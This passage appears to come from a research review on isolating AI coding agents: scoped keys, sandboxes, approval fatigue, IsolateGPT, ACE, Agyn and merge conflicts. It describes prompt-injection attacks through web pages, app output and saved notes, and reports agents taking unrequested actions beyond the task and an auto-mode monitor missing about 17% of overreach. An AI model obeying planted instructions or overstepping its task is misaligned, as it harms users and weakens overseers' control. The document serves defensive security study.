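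Narrow keys limit the damage if a proxy fails. In the online shop example, the developer could create a GitHub key for that one repository and let it expire after the job. Docker makes stored keys available to every sandbox by default, but lets developers assign one to a single sandbox. Anthropic gives each Cowork session a limited token that it can revoke without affecting the user's own login. Narrow keys also mean more keys to create, track and replace, and a job may stop halfway because its key lacks a permission.

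### What remains after a task

Suppose the three agents finish the import feature and the user gives them a new job. If they keep the old container, the altered testing library will still be installed, and a background program from the first job may still be running.

MAPTA deals with this by creating a new container for every job and adding only the credentials for that job. When the job ends, it removes the container and the credentials but keeps the evidence it found and a minimal set of logs. This matches NVIDIA's advice to manage a sandbox's lifetime, but every job has to install its tools again and can't continue from an earlier session.

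Deleting the container doesn't clean the project directory or anything the agents saved elsewhere. Anthropic warns that hostile text can survive in an agent's memory, project instruction files, mounted workspaces and the saved state of scheduled agents. The agent then reloads the text each time it starts. In the example, the coder might save a note that every supplier import needs the extra step. A later coder would read the note even in a new container, after someone had deleted the price list.

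Anthropic expects start-up checks on this material to become more common. These checks can miss hostile text, especially when it looks like an ordinary project note. A developer could also start each job with empty memory, but the agent would then lose useful lessons from earlier jobs.

Approvals can persist too. In Kennedy's test of Docker Sandboxes, the approval remained after he deleted the sandbox, so creating a new microVM didn't give the developer another chance to decide.

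Developers sometimes save a configured container as an image to avoid setting it up again. If they publish an image that contains a key, attackers can find the key quickly. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 container images with decoy keys for Amazon's cloud service (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, the median time before someone used an AWS key was 51 seconds, and every AWS key was used within 15 minutes.

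The attackers sometimes tested an OpenAI key and waited weeks before spending its balance. Someone may therefore have a developer's key even if no unusual charges appear on the first day. In the second round, the researchers restricted the permissions of some OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and nobody used those keys to consume tokens. This supports restricting key permissions, although the experiment involved keys in public images rather than attacks on running agents.

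Deleting everything also makes it harder to investigate an attack, so developers need to keep logs outside the sandbox. Isolation can limit what those logs contain. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Whether human approval closes the gaps

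Some might object that these precautions are unnecessary if a person approves every command, since the user could reject the unfamiliar library, the new hook or the connection to an outside server. Approval can work in such cases, particularly when the request is unusual and the user understands it.

But the test command in the example looks the same in every round, so the user can't tell from it what the coder has put into the code that the tests will run. To judge the command properly, the user would have to read the changes each time, which would remove much of the benefit of having agents do the work.

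People also get used to approving requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most requests may have been harmless. Experienced users allowed actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupted the agent more often when it went off course.

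Anthropic responded by putting Claude Code in an operating-system sandbox, which reduced permission requests by 84%. Its three main products now use different forms of containment:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the user has to judge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Nothing about individual commands | The agent can't reach the files on the user's computer |
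| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer, with writes limited to the workspace and the network off by default | Actions that go beyond those limits | The user must understand shell commands |
| Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Which folders and connections to allow | A slower start and less visibility for security software |

The claude.ai container runs on gVisor, software that adds a layer between the container and the host's kernel. Anthropic relies on the user's judgment most in Claude Code because Claude Code's users are mainly developers. Anthropic doesn't expect Cowork's users to recognise a dangerous shell command.

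NVIDIA also warns that people may approve requests out of habit, but it still recommends asking every time an action would break the isolation rules. It considers one approval that covers many later actions inadequate. In the Docker flaw, for example, approving a kit once let later versions send the key elsewhere. But asking every time could produce so many requests that people stop reading them.

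To keep requests rare, NVIDIA sorts actions into four groups:

- The company permanently blocks access to its most sensitive files, and users can't override the block.
- Agents can freely read and write in the workspace, except for configuration files.
- The company permits a few specific actions outside the workspace that the work requires.
- Everything else needs the user's approval each time.

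In the online shop example, the agents could then write and test code without interruption, but they would need the user's approval to connect to a new server. The user would have fewer decisions to make, but this approach depends on someone setting sensible rules beforehand.

A model can also take over some approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks commands before they run. Anthropic reports that it stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. This helps users who would otherwise approve nearly everything, but about 17% of the overreaching actions still get through. Anthropic therefore recommends auto mode as an extra check inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

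## Designs that give each agent its own sandbox

If the coder and the tester in the online shop example had separate sandboxes, the coder couldn't tamper with the tester's testing library. But they would still need to exchange code and test results, and each would still need some access to the outside. Separating agents fully takes five things:

- **An execution environment** for each agent, so that one agent's programs can't open another's files.
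- **A context** for each agent, so that text one agent reads doesn't automatically reach the others' models.
- **Credentials** for each agent, with only the permissions its own job needs.
- **A network identity** for each agent, so that a service can tell which agent is calling and refuse the wrong one.
- **A controlled channel**, where program code checks what passes between agents.

Microsoft Agent Framework's microVM for each block of code doesn't provide all this, because the tools the code calls still run in one shared process. IsolateGPT and Agyn come closer.

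### IsolateGPT: separate apps around a hub

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier research design, a prototype assistant built on GPT-4 that aims to protect users who install apps from developers they can't fully trust. Each app is a written description plus functions that a model can call. In an ordinary assistant, all apps share one context. IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, model instance and memory, together called a spoke, so each app works as a separate agent. Spokes can communicate only through a central hub.

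Suppose a user asks the assistant to email a report stored on a cloud drive:

1. The hub's operator, which is ordinary program code without a model, receives the request. A planning model in the hub chooses the email app and notes that the cloud drive app may have to help.
2. The operator starts a spoke for the email app. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any data the app needs.
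3. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. Its spoke has an operator of its own, which asks the hub for that function without knowing which apps the user has installed.
4. The hub replies with the required format for the request and the response, plus a temporary identifier for the other spoke.
5. The email spoke fills in the request. The hub shows it to the user and, if the user agrees, passes it to the cloud drive spoke.
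6. The cloud drive spoke checks the format, fetches the file and returns it by the same route, again with the user's consent.
7. The user approves the email before the app sends it.

Code can check a date or a web address, but it can't reliably detect hostile instructions in free text. IsolateGPT therefore relies on users to screen free-text messages, and warns them when an app makes a request that wasn't in the hub's plan. Users can allow some exchanges permanently or for one session, but must approve irreversible actions each time.

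The processes share the host's kernel, so the boundary is weaker than a microVM's. A filter restricts which requests they can make to the kernel, and other limits cover memory, processor time and file size. Each app can contact only its own internet domain.

### How well IsolateGPT worked

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that had the same features but no isolation. In one test, a hostile taxi app included an instruction for the model to add $10 to a rival app's fares. The attack worked when the apps shared a context but failed in IsolateGPT because the instruction never reached the rival's spoke.

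The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks from an extended version of an existing benchmark. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning. The researchers assumed that users would reject these requests, but didn't test this with real users. They left out attacks confined to a single app, such as an email that takes over the email app.

Isolation didn't make the assistant less accurate on the functionality tests. Wu and colleagues report that for 75.73% of queries, it added less than 30% to the response time. But 42 of the 103 queries used no app at all, and the averages were much worse when several apps took part:

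| Type of query | Number | Without isolation | IsolateGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Apps that exchange data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

The last row is the most relevant to a team of agents. These times exclude any wait for a person to grant permissions, because the researchers granted them all automatically. IsolateGPT also cost 1.85 times as much to run on a tenth of the queries.

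Most of the extra time was spent planning and retrieving data from memory, so faster models would reduce it. The test also started every spoke from scratch, whereas a real assistant could keep them running.

### Attacks on the hub

Attackers can also target a central hub. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) showed that a hostile app's output could disrupt IsolateGPT's execution or hijack the part of the hub that manages execution. A hostile app's description could also manipulate the hub's planner. Wu and colleagues had assumed that someone reviews descriptions before users can install the apps, so only the attacks through output work under their assumptions.

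In ACE, a model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. The system then matches each step to an installed app, checks the plan against rules on where data may go, and runs the apps in isolation without letting their output change the plan. Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped their own attacks and every attack in the benchmark that Wu and colleagues had extended. Like CaMeL, it would presumably do poorly on tasks where the next step depends on what an app returns.

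### Agyn: separate containers and identities

Agyn is an open-source platform for companies that run many agents. Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, built it on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines. It can run existing coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and handles a task as follows:

1. A user or another agent sends a message in a thread, which is a conversation about one task.
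2. Agyn looks up the secrets the agent needs and requests a new network identity for it.
3. It starts a pod, a group of containers that run together, and attaches the agent's saved workspace. The agent has one container, and each server that provides its tools normally has another.
4. Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it. A GitHub key, for instance, would typically go to the GitHub tool server and not to the agent.
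5. When the agent contacts a company service, the connection carries the agent's identity. Access rules determine which services it can reach, and further rules determine who can take part in a thread.
6. After five idle minutes, by default, Agyn stops the pod and deletes the identity. The workspace and message history remain for the next message.

Agyn covers more of the five requirements than IsolateGPT does. Each running agent has its own containers and an identity that lasts only as long as its pod. But the channel between agents is less strictly controlled. Agyn controls who can join a thread, but Benkovich and Valkov describe no check on what agents write there. The saved workspace can also carry a hostile file into the next pod.

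Benkovich and Valkov, who both work for the company that makes Agyn, compare it with four other platforms in a table of seven features. By their own assessment, only Agyn has all seven. They mark four features of Amazon's AgentCore with a symbol that can mean either "partial support" or "unknown status". The paper reports no attack tests and no measurements of start-up time or overhead.

### Whether a compromised model can leak credentials

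Benkovich and Valkov claim that even a compromised model "cannot leak credentials". If the coder in Agyn follows a hostile instruction from a web page, its shell commands can't open a GitHub key held in its tool server's container, because that container's files and processes are separate from those in the coder's own. This separation is a real improvement on a shared container.

But, as with Docker's proxy, the coder can still use a key that it can't read, for instance by asking the tool server to publish private code. To the server, this is an ordinary request from an authorized agent. Security researchers call such a server a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked by another party into misusing its legitimate authority. Agyn's access rules wouldn't stop the request, because the coder needs the server for its normal work.

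Even the narrow claim about reading credentials depends on some conditions:

- The developer has to keep every secret out of the agent's container.
- The tool server must never include its key in a reply, such as a detailed error message.
- The server mustn't send the key to an address the agent chooses. Docker's proxy made a similar mistake when it sent real keys to an attacker's server.

The containers in a pod also share a loopback interface, the internal connection that programs on one machine use to reach each other, so a compromised tool server might be able to send requests to another. Benkovich and Valkov don't describe how the servers check who is calling.

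Permissions can also outlast their purpose. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it ends. Agyn's identities don't last as long as an ordinary API key, but they do last as long as the pod, which may cover several subtasks.

Agents can also misuse their access without an attacker. In a benchmark that Rashidi cites, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't include the limits of the task, and in 0.0% when it did. The agent had permission for these actions, so tighter access control wouldn't necessarily have prevented them.

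### Scoped contexts

Separate containers don't control what enters a model's context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent program to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, tools as system calls and the context as memory. An operating system normally stops one process from reading another's memory. Pirch and colleagues looked for a similar protection in four general-purpose assistants: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw.

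They found no deliberate isolation between tool calls in any of them. Each tool's output goes into the same context, where it can influence the next call. A hostile web page could therefore affect the command the model then gives to a shell tool.

The four assistants also failed to separate users. In one attack, one user gave the assistant a secret and another asked for it. The attack worked on all four, including NemoClaw, which runs the whole assistant in a container. The container protected the host, but both users' data was inside it.

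An attack counted as successful if it worked once in three attempts, and the main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. In a repeat of this attack on IronClaw with GPT-5.5, the model looked up the secret but returned only a redacted version. The data was still accessible, so the user's privacy depended on whether the model redacted it.

Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data the call needs and explicit channels for input and output. The program could clean or summarise a tool's output before passing it on, and label where each piece of text came from. For an assistant with several users, it could keep a separate session history and workspace for each user.

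IsolateGPT did some of this for whole apps, and subagents in Deep Agents also start with a fresh context. Scoped contexts would apply the idea to individual tool calls. Pirch and colleagues didn't build or test scoped contexts, and they excluded coding agents from their study. Coding would be a hard case because an agent fixing a bug often needs the exact error message from the last test, and a summary might leave out the important line.

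### Git worktrees separate edits, not access

Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, offers a much simpler kind of separation. A git worktree is an extra working directory attached to an existing repository. Each worktree normally has its own branch, a separate line of changes. The coder can rewrite a file in one worktree while the tester uses the old version in another, without either overwriting the other's work. Someone merges the branches later.

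A worktree is an ordinary directory, not a security boundary. An agent with a shell can open another agent's worktree if both run under the same user account. Worktrees of one repository also share its history and, by default, its hooks. If the coder adds a hook, git may run it when the tester saves a change. A worktree also doesn't limit network access or hide keys.

Putting each worktree in its own container would add a boundary, but git also needs files from the main repository. If the containers can all write to those files, the agents can still change each other's hooks. Giving each agent a separate clone, a full copy of the repository, avoids this. The agents can then exchange changes through a server that controls who may update each branch.

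### The cost of merging separate work

Separate copies postpone conflicts until someone merges the work. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges between 747 pairs of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) made by coding agents. Git found conflicting edits in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% from different products. The paper concludes that uncoordinated work will keep failing, which seems too strong, since about four in five same-product pairs had no such conflict.

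Changes can also merge cleanly and still break the program. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a shop where one agent makes price lookups faster by keeping recent prices in memory. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices in the database but doesn't clear the prices in memory. Each change works alone, but when they are combined, customers see old prices.

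Xia and colleagues tested how often such failures occur. On tasks they built for the test, the combined changes failed in 97% of runs with GPT-5.5. On pairs of real changes to Django, a Python web framework, they failed in one of 834 runs. Neither figure is a good estimate for everyday work, because the built tasks were designed to cause failures and the real changes had already been through human review. The researchers had also excluded pairs of real changes with conflicting edits.

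*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent that knew both of two requests with two agents that each knew only one. In one kind of task, the requests called for incompatible edits to the same code, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent succeeded on 62% of these tasks, but two working in parallel without knowing about each other succeeded on only 16%. When the two changes merely had to fit together, success fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two.

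The researchers designed the tasks with incompatible edits so that simply combining two separate solutions would fail. In both kinds of task, the agents worked for different people. A planner that divides one job could avoid many of these clashes by giving related changes to the same agent.

### Lost knowledge and unmeasured costs

Messages can replace some of the knowledge that agents lose when they work separately. In tasks that Xia and colleagues built, a short description of the other agent's change rescued 82% of runs. But the description was accurate and the change was already finished, which is rarely true while two agents work at once.

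Mediratta and colleagues let agents write their own messages as they worked. This recovered only a small part of the lost performance and used more tokens. The agents usually discussed the right topics, but they sometimes read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Agents that took turns on the same code did better, succeeding in about half the tasks, but taking turns means each agent has to wait for the other.

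IsolateGPT's timings include starting each spoke but don't list that time separately. A microVM starts quickly enough to add little to queries that take 20 seconds or more. Agyn's pods may take longer to start, particularly if a machine has to download the container image first. Rashidi reports that the DeltaBox system can save or restore a sandbox's state in a few milliseconds, which could make it faster to return an agent to a clean state between tasks.

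Neither Wu and colleagues nor Benkovich and Valkov measured the overhead of duplicating files. Each sandbox may need its own libraries and a copy of the project, and this overhead could be trivial for a small script but substantial for a large project. Sandboxes can safely share read-only copies of libraries, but an agent that installs a new version needs its own copy.

It is also unclear whether separate sandboxes offer better value than stricter permissions. Rashidi reviewed five papers on isolation and six on access control, and found none that compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark.

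Some of the information that isolation keeps from an agent is information the agent shouldn't have. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user told a health app about recent heart surgery and later booked a flight through a travel app. The assistant without isolation passed the medical details to the travel app. IsolateGPT asked for permission first, and when the user refused, the travel app had to ask for the missing booking details.
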